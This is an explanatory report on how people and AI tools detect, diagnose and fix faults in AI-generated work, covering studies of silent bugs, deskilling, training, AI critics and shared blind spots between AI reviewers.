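Ahmadzadeh and colleagues examined students' errors and debugging activity and, in line with Fitzgerald's study, found that many who understood programming well had not learned to debug effectively. A defender of the nested view could reply that a good student on an introductory course isn't yet a good programmer. Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly (2023) provide some support for this. They had three students think aloud while debugging, and found that shaky knowledge of programming and a lack of precision held them back. Some of what looks like poor debugging may therefore be poor programming that an easier task didn't expose. But if "good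 programmer" means someone who can also find faults, the nested view is true by definition and no longer helps anyone choose a checker.

### An experiment on silent faults

In all these debugging exercises, people knew there was something to find. Dissanayake and colleagues removed that advantage in *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 experiment in which 36 people each used an AI coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two it had a visible fault, so the automatic checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent fault that passed the checks.

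Participants couldn't finish a task until the checks passed. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. One silent-fault task had no usable outcome, which left 71.

One of these tasks resembles the sales report. The function had to add up each gym member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds too. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose the fault. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible but would miss the fault, because the code handles cancelled charges correctly. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would get the full charge instead of zero, which would make the fault obvious.

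Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks. Their counts give the pass rate at each stage and allow a rough estimate of how many faults participants would have fixed by this route if they had always passed one stage and their pass rates at the others had stayed the same.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Pass rate from the stage before | Estimated fixes if everyone passed this stage |
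|---|---|---|---|
| Had a silent fault to find | 71 | | |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 92% | 28 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% | 42 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 | 88% | 30 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 | 86% | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% | 30 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly. This brought the total fixed to 28 out of 71, or 39%.

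Participants lost by far the most tasks when choosing what to check. In 25 of the 45 tasks that dropped out, the participant did extra checking but no check relevant to the fault. In 23 tasks, the participant only made a generic check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying for what. Five more participants checked for a plausible risk unrelated to the fault. Perfect repair would have added about four fixes, while perfect choice of a relevant check would have added about 16. The second estimate is somewhat generous, because people who couldn't think of a relevant check might also have done worse at the later stages.

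One fault appeared if two classes in the same room ran back to back, another if a member attended two different classes, and a third if someone had typed the same tag as both "HIIT" and "hiit". Anyone in the experiment could have exposed these faults by running such examples, which would have taken a minute, but they first had to think that the code might go wrong on cases like back-to-back classes or repeated members.

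Flagging a silent fault therefore requires a guess about its cause, though the guess can be rough. A participant who tests a refund suspects that the code mishandles refunds, without knowing which line does it. That suspicion is the first hypothesis of a diagnosis, so when the test fails, the participant has both flagged the fault and explained a good part of it. The work doesn't divide neatly here into one person flagging the fault and another then diagnosing it. The participants would not have needed to guess if they had had an outside reference, such as the accounts employee's bank total.

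In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the fault but didn't understand what the output meant. Once they recognised a fault, they fixed it in 26 of 30 cases. That rate is somewhat lower than the one Fitzgerald and colleagues found, but in both studies people usually corrected the faults they found.

### Who caught the silent faults?

The table counts tasks rather than people, so it shows where the difficulty was but not whether participants who failed at one stage were good at another. Differences between participants are more useful for testing the three views.

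| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Silent faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

Skill at production seems to help, as the nested view implies, but this may depend on the task, because Kaufman and colleagues found no such advantage for experienced programmers judging assertions. Skill is also far from enough. The advanced participants said they were comfortable writing complex programs, yet they left about four in ten silent faults in place in single short functions.

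The groups are very small. Six beginners had at most 12 silent-fault tasks and fixed two, so one more fix would have raised their rate to about 25%. The overall link between skill and success was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Success depended more on the particular fault than on the participant's level. Participants fixed the refund fault in 9 of 12 tasks, but they fixed the back-to-back classes fault, in which the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", in only 1 of 12.

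The experiment found no detectable difference in thoroughness or number of faults fixed between people who often gave AI agents multi-step tasks and people who rarely did. With 36 participants, it could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to treat heavy use of agents as a qualification for checking their work.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough were not reliably more thorough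 than others. Participants also spent longer on the faults they caught (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into fixing them.

Suspicion seems to matter as well as skill. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and many learned that code which passed the checks could still be wrong. Their success rate on silent faults then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking about as often as before (92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the fault in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice with the set-up may explain part of the improvement.

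A visible failure may have had a similar but short-lived effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, the same person, with the same knowledge, can check code fairly well in one task and poorly soon afterwards. None of the three views allows for that, because they all treat flagging as something a person either can or can't do.

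The line between generic and relevant checking isn't exact. One researcher classified what the participants did, and a second, who independently classified about a quarter of the material, agreed in 75% of cases. The classification also relies largely on visible actions, so a participant who silently thought through the right case while reading the code might not get credit for it. The researchers planted the faults in short functions, whereas a current agent working on a large project may make quite different ones.

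### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed people with a wider range of experience, but did not test their skill. Its 162 respondents practise vibe coding, which means describing the software one wants, letting an AI write it, and judging it mainly by running it. A third had no formal programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals.

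The three groups responded similarly to statements that AI-written code is often fragile, that it suits demonstrations better than real use, and that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems. They also reported similar experiences of code that looked right but then did not work properly.

People without training, novices and professionals differed in how they dealt with problems in AI-written code. They rated their agreement with the statement "Sometimes I give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code" on a five-point scale, and the median answer was 4 (agree) among people without training, 3 among novices and 2 (disagree) among professionals. People without training were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging by hand. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it, and only people without training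 said they never do.

Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception-action gap", meaning that people at every level of experience know about the flaws but only the more experienced can deal with them. They present it as a hypothesis because they asked people about their habits and didn't watch them work. Some of the reported habits don't fit it well, since the groups did not differ significantly on five of the seven statements about checking, including one about testing or reviewing the code carefully before use. Professionals may also have been more or less willing than the others to admit to cutting corners.

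People who spent more hours a week writing code without AI reported checking more and re-asking less. After the researchers controlled for those hours, and for how long and how heavily people had used vibe coding, the labels "novice" and "professional" no longer predicted either habit. This suggests that doing the work oneself goes with better checking, as the nested view implies, although people who like to understand their code may do more of both.

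The survey is weaker evidence about flagging than the word "perception" suggests, because it didn't ask anyone to pick out faulty programs. Someone who agrees that AI-written code is often fragile has an opinion about the base rate. That opinion may shift their criterion, but it doesn't improve their sensitivity, since a person who knows that one program in five is faulty still has to work out which one.

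### Which view fits which fault

The view that work is easier to judge than to produce is right about flagging visible faults, since people don't need to know programming to believe an error message. Diagnosing those faults is the hard part, and there the evidence better supports the view that the skills are separate, because some people who write good programs are poor at finding bugs even when they know the bugs are there.

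The view that work is easier to judge than to produce also fits silent faults that people can find by checking the output against an outside reference. The accounts employee couldn't have prepared the sales report but could still spot the fault in it. An employer who wants more people to catch such faults can give them a reference, which is usually quicker than teaching them a new skill.

The easier-to-judge view is weakest when a fault is silent and the checker has no reference to compare the output with. The checker then has to think of what might be wrong, which requires knowing the requirements and the usual ways of failing to meet them. Flagging and diagnosis draw on the same knowledge in these cases, much as the nested view holds, and people who can do the work have more of it. But they don't always use it, as the advanced programmers' missed faults suggest. The best person to check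 for such faults is someone who knows the work and has practice thinking of cases that might break it.

Whether repair is a separate skill depends on how much of the work the fault affects. Once someone has found that the filter in step 3 ignores refunds, a programmer who couldn't have designed the whole report can still correct the filter. But if the agent had built the report on the wrong database, repairing it would mean redoing most of it, which only someone able to produce the report could do.

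## How are these skills learned, and does working with AI weaken them?

People who are good at catching silent faults usually learned by doing the work themselves. If AI does that work instead, employers may end up with fewer people who can check it. Engineers raised the same concern about automated plants in the early 1980s.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people, who must also take over when the automatic controllers fail. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than running it normally. But they have less skill than before because they no longer get regular practice running the plant by hand.

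An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that someone who has only watched the automatic controllers for years may handle the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Knowledge for diagnosing faults also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. They build that knowledge by trying things and seeing whether they work, which someone who only watches can't do. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

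Suppose the retailer's agent has produced correct sales reports for two years before the one with the $40,000 surplus. The accounts employee can still flag the faulty report by looking at the bank total. But the analyst hasn't opened the agent's intermediate files in all that time and may have forgotten how the database marks refunds. An analyst who joined after the retailer began using the agent may never have known. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

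Loss of skill is one part of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching an automated system perform worse when they take over than people who were controlling it all along. They also know less about what the system has just been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who must take over immediately has to act on very little information. Even highly motivated people can also keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

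When an AI's work can wait, an analyst who doesn't know what the agent has done mainly loses time, because they can read its record before changing anything. Waiting doesn't restore a lost skill, but people who use AI for programming or writing may read and edit its output all day, so they may get more practice than Bainbridge's operators did. Studies need to test separately whether that practice is enough for people still learning a skill and for people who already have it.

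### Learning something new with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Trio lets a program do other things while it waits, such as when a website is slow to respond. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Participants had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

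The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the other group's average may be closer to 65%. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could identify and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible explanation is that programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one for those with AI. Many of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so they had to work out ideas that later appeared in the quiz. The quiz didn't ask anyone to write code, so it didn't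 test repair.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
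| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask about concepts may learn more whether or not they use AI, and people who are already struggling may be more likely to ask the AI to fix their code. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

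The experiment lasted about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that a quiz taken immediately afterwards may not predict what people will know in a year. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises some longer studies which suggest that the problem can persist. In one, high-school students with ordinary ChatGPT got 48% higher grades on maths practice but 17% lower grades on exams without AI. A version that gave hints avoided the loss. In a three-month experiment, AI improved patent lawyers' drafts while they were using it, but on a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better on average than the control group. More of the junior lawyers did either well or badly. Working with AI can also teach people something. When a call centre's AI assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they did before they got it.

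The experiment also can't show that programmers get worse at work they already know, because the material was new to everyone. But programmers have to learn new libraries throughout their careers, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

Many programmers now use agents, which need much less human involvement than a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, since the people who had the assistant write everything scored poorly. That prediction may depend on what people do with the time an agent saves. Someone who spends it asking the agent to explain its code might learn as much as the two people in the table's first row.

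### Learning over several years

Yao studied learning over a longer period, using the 2018 to 2025 records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter rated contests. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for practice patterns that AI use would probably produce: solving more puzzles at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per solved puzzle, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. Quick retries are often debugging, so a person who makes fewer of them may be getting less practice at diagnosis.

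Some of these users had also reached the finals of one of two international contests, which take place under supervision and without AI. Among those who had not, users with stronger signs of AI use improved less after ChatGPT's release. Their ratings rose about 18 points less for each additional standard deviation in these signs, compared with an average gain of about 300 points. There was no clear link among the finalists. At the university contest's finals, teams whose recent entrants' practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern did slightly better, solving less than a fifth of a problem more per standard deviation. Teams with recent entrants solved 4.8 problems on average.

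Yao's explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them while others use it to practise better, and that contests without AI filter out the first group. This fits the differences Shen and Tamkin found between people who delegated to AI and people who asked it questions. But observational data can't show that AI caused the slower improvement. Someone who is losing interest in contests may hand more puzzles to AI and also improve less, and taking away the AI wouldn't necessarily help them.

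The signs may not reflect AI use. The shift in practice did not clearly coincide with ChatGPT's release, and the gap between older and newer users was largest on hard puzzles, where AI was less likely to be right the first time. However, Yao found that before AI arrived, skilled users were no more likely to show the pattern, so it isn't simply a sign of skill. The contrast between finalists and other users also depends on excluding less active users. When Yao included them, finalists with stronger signs of AI use also gained less.

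The ratings mainly measure how well people produce solutions to puzzles. These users were not asked to find faults in someone else's program, so the study is indirect evidence about the skills needed to check AI work.

### Losing a skill one already has

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations.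 In the three months after, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4%.

The doctors were looking for growths, not for the AI's mistakes. But a doctor who finds fewer growths without help will presumably also notice fewer of the ones the AI misses, so the result is relevant to flagging AI errors.

Something other than lost skill may explain at least part of the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

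Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the rate before the AI was introduced, though chance could explain that difference. This result doesn't show whether the doctors lost skill. They may have, with the AI making up for some of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

Other researchers raised similar doubts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution in attributing the decline to AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation and reports no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

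Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
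| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases, but a loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Doctors may, for example, look less carefully while they are used to having help. If so, they would perform worst on the days when the AI is unavailable.

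A study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway. The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes experienced people lose one.

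### Training people to find faults

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to have operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The retailer could have an analyst prepare every sixth sales report without the agent. This would maintain the analyst's knowledge of the orders and the database, but it would give them little practice with faults, which may not turn up for months. Training can provide that practice by including deliberate faults.

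| Training | What it trains | What people practise on |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of control panels | Flagging and recognising familiar faults | Plant faults |
| Simple network simulators | Diagnosis | Artificial networks |
| Plant simulators | Flagging, diagnosis and compensation | Simulated plants |
| Debugging lessons | Localisation | Ordinary programs with planted bugs |
| Known cases with feedback | Flagging | Images of blood cells |

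None of these exercises used AI output or trained repair. Even in Jelsma and Bijlstra's plant simulator, the operator sends a crew to do the repair. The lack of repair training may matter less than it seems, since people can usually fix a simple fault once they have found it.

Jelsma and Bijlstra describe an argument that, for research on training, it matters more that a simulator poses the same kinds of problem as a real plant than that it looks like one. According to Bainbridge, people can learn to recognise some faults from pictures, but they need a running simulator to learn faults that appear only as changes over time, and a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones or teach them which correction to choose.

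Jelsma and Bijlstra cite evidence that favours teaching operators procedures for managing faults over giving them theory-heavy courses. Bainbridge's explanation is that people who learn theory without practical exercises don't understand much of it and soon forget it. But procedures can't cover every fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, such as half-splitting, and letting trainees practise on rare faults that the trainer knows about and they don't.

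But general strategies may not be enough for beginners. In *Context-Specific Instruction*, Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025) had 44 computer science students look for planted bugs in four weekly sessions and again three weeks later. The students were given either no instructions, abstract guidelines, concrete steps, or concrete steps with examples tied to the program. After one session, the students with examples found 80% of the bugs, while the other groups found between 20% and 44%. The students with examples still found 80% after the three-week break, and were faster too.

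Each group had only about 11 students, and some of the advantage may have come from hints about the particular program, which wouldn't help with another one. The students also knew that each program contained exactly one bug, so the lessons didn't train them to notice that something was wrong.

Practising on planted errors with feedback can teach people to flag errors, although users of the labelling app that Epping and colleagues studied may only have become more willing to flag cells, not better at telling them apart. Feedback may also help people check AI output, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more silent faults after seeing how well their first solutions had worked. General teaching about AI is less promising, since it didn't stop planted errors from misleading the doctors in Pakistan.

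Bainbridge warned against making an automatic system fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An employer who plants faults in an AI's live reports could cause the same problem. Planting them in copies of old reports would be safer.

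## Which of these tasks can AI tools take over?

Training people to check AI work is slow, and so is the checking, so many organisations now use a second AI tool to check the first one's output. A tool might flag the total in the sales report, search the record of the agent's run for the faulty step, or rewrite the filter. Tools already flag many faults that people miss, but they are much less reliable at identifying the faulty step. In a test on long runs, strong models from 2026 identified it correctly in only about a third of cases.

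### How an AI critic works

A critic is a language model that receives a request and an answer to it, and comments on what is wrong with the answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which quoted passages of AI-written code and commented on each.

Training a critic requires someone who knows which criticisms are right. OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained one model to predict these rankings, then trained the critic to write critiques that this model rated highly.

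CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also raised more false alarms, reporting bugs that didn't exist or issues that were trivial. OpenAI could adjust this trade-off by generating several critiques and scoring them with a bonus for listing more problems. A larger bonus led to more bugs caught but also more false alarms, as happens when a person flags problems more readily.

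Contractors working with the critic started from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added them. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and they raised fewer false alarms than the critic but more than people working alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms.

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 and saw only short pieces of code. Newer AI reviewers can open the rest of a project and run the code. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model with these abilities caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The extra information made it better at telling good code from bad, which a bonus for longer lists of problems can't do. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer checks every change to the company's internal code, and that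 over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through current models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake.

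A critic's verdict can also be worse than its comments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review corrections to code, some of them plausible but wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code worked but passed the correction anyway. The concern wasn't necessarily the right one, but a person who reads only "pass" or "fail" wouldn't see it.

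### When a person and a critic review together

People and AI tools make different mistakes, so a team could in principle do better than either alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured the possible improvement on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a claim was true. Claude Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly, and groups of three people answered 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

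Giving people the AI's help didn't achieve this. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from the AI, each with a short reason. Per 1,000 questions, the results work out roughly as follows:

| | People alone | People with the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the AI was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Right where the AI was right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Total right | 625 | 617 |

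Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected only slightly more than half as many of the AI's errors. In a second kind of help, a different AI split each question into smaller ones and answered most of them. This raised overall accuracy by two points but also reduced corrections. Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused these differences, but the pattern fits the automation bias that radiologists showed. An employer who measures only a team's overall accuracy could therefore miss the loss of its most useful corrections.

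People seem to gain more when a tool shows them evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a tool that searched the web to check sentences from AI answers. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the tool.

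This division of labour raised accuracy from 87.7% for the tool alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could also see the tool's search results and quotations. When the tool also displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. Its explanations had the same drawback as the AI-written comments that failed to help programmers judge assertions.

The method isn't dependable yet. As people got better at checking sentences, even the evidence stopped helping them. Shi, Jain and colleagues later tried 260 combinations of ways to divide questions between people and AI. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the more accurate of the two alone. Dividing questions this way works only if the tool has low confidence when it is wrong.

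Help with narrow, well-defined checks looks more promising. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites passages in court filings from cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. Reviewers used it to check whether each filing met a list of requirements. They were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement, with no evidence that they missed more problems. A citation gives reviewers something to look up, as the bank total does for the accounts employee.

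### Can a tool find the faulty step?

Experts took about 27 minutes to label each failed run in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, so a tool that could do this reliably would save a lot of work. The group's first automated methods, in 2025, gave a model the whole record at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step where the mistake occurred.

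Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on runs from the same benchmark. The short runs averaged about nine steps and the long ones about 29.

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
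| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages for long runs appear to come from only 28 runs, so the difference between 36% and 39% is one run. Anthropic has released newer models than Opus 5, and they may do better.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because there are fewer agents than steps. If one agent acted ten times, a tool could choose any of those ten steps and still name the right agent, but only one is the right step. Opus 5 chose a wrong step by the right agent 46% of the time on the long runs and 16% on the short ones. Tools also tend to choose later steps that look worse than the original mistake. Experts often disagree about the step too, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

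The agent's name alone may not help much. In the sales example, one agent carried out all eight steps, so the analyst would learn nothing from its name. Neither score measures whether a tool can explain the error, so a tool could get full marks for choosing step 3 without working out why the refunds were still there.

Some of the weakness may come from how models produce their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while reading the record. For a small open model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the step in 48% of short runs, while the model's written answers were right at most 14% of the time. The classifier trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may have partly learned where mistakes usually occur in those runs.

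Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used activations without training on such labels. Their method scores each step for signs of error, then passes part of a later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on. This is meant to stop an obvious failure at the end from hiding its cause. With another small open model, the method found the step in 48% of short runs and 34% of long ones, about as often as Opus 5 did when asked directly. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different sets of runs.

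An analyst can start with the step the tool names as faulty. If the work is correct before that step and wrong after it, two checks confirm the location, whereas half-splitting a 29-step run takes up to five. But a tool that is right 36% of the time would probably save less than one check on average, because the analyst still has to search when it is wrong. It would help more on records where half-splitting doesn't work.

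### Finding a mistake and correcting it

Language models once had the same weakness as the students who could fix bugs but often failed to find them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step puzzle solutions written by PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first mistake in each solution that had one. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes in such puzzles were. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding them, was right 52.9% of the time.

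To test correction, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. It kept the steps before the mistake, wrote a different version of the faulty step, and continued from there. Having the location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. The model corrected between 18% and 44% of them, depending on the type of puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when it started again from a random step.

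The test may also overstate how much skill correction took. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, point out that continuing from a correct beginning requires only the ability to solve the puzzle in the first place. PaLM 2 didn't have to understand the mistake or preserve any later work, whereas the programmer who repairs the sales report has to do both.

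Two later studies tested whether models still struggled to find mistakes:

- Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked models for the first wrong step in students' answers to maths problems. GPT-4o found it in 54% of the easier problems, and in 64% when it also had a correct solution. Models that could solve a problem were hardly better at finding the student's mistake in it.
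- Samanta and colleagues had models write their reasoning as separate steps instead of continuous text. When they told the models that an answer was wrong, models were much better at going back to a point before the first mistake, and doing so made a successful correction two to four times as likely.

The second study suggests that the main difficulty had shifted to noticing which answers were wrong. When the models had to decide this for themselves, they turned 10.9% of the right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Returning to the original answer whenever a model couldn't settle on a correction made the overall effect positive for most models.

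All the models in these studies are now old or fairly small, so the general claim that language models can't find reasoning errors is out of date. Current models would probably find mistakes in simple puzzles easily. But the 2026 results on agents' runs show that finding the source of an error in a long record is still difficult, and nobody has repeated Tyen and colleagues' full comparison on such records with the newest models.

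*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* reports an experiment in which 25 programmers had up to two hours to correct nine faulty programs. Ten could use GPT-4o mini, and 15 worked without AI. The group without AI typically solved more tasks and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. Nobody using the AI solved the hardest task. The experiment is weak evidence about current tools because GPT-4o mini is a small and now outdated model.

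Less experienced programmers did better with the AI and experienced ones did worse, but splitting 25 people by experience leaves very small groups. The researchers assigned people at random, but the four who did not take part were all from the AI group, which could have made the groups less comparable. The programs were in Eiffel, a language that few people use.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

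An AI reviewer may approve a mistake because it would have made the same one. If the sales agent treats every paid order as a sale, a reviewer built on the same model may do the same and miss the error in the filter. This arrangement is common. Trębacz explains that at OpenAI, the code reviewer and the code writer are part of the same model.

Suppose one reviewer catches 70 of 100 faults. A second, equally good reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the first's would catch 21 of the remaining 30, leaving nine. If the second reviewer has exactly the same blind spots as the first, all 30 remain.

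AI reviewers seem to fall between these extremes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two AI models' errors, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that when two AI reviewers commented on scientific papers, pairs of their comments made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two kinds of AI judge tended to make mistakes on the same items.

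*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three leading models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This seems to be evidence against shared blind spots, but it doesn't rule them out. If two judges each made unrelated errors on 20% of items, both would be wrong on 4% of items and at least one would be wrong on 36%, an overlap of 11%. So even 16% could be more than chance would produce.

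The simplest response is to have a different model review the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by that other company's best model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a different company was no better than Claude. In Litvak's experiment, all the systems together caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best single system, though combining reviews also adds together their false alarms.

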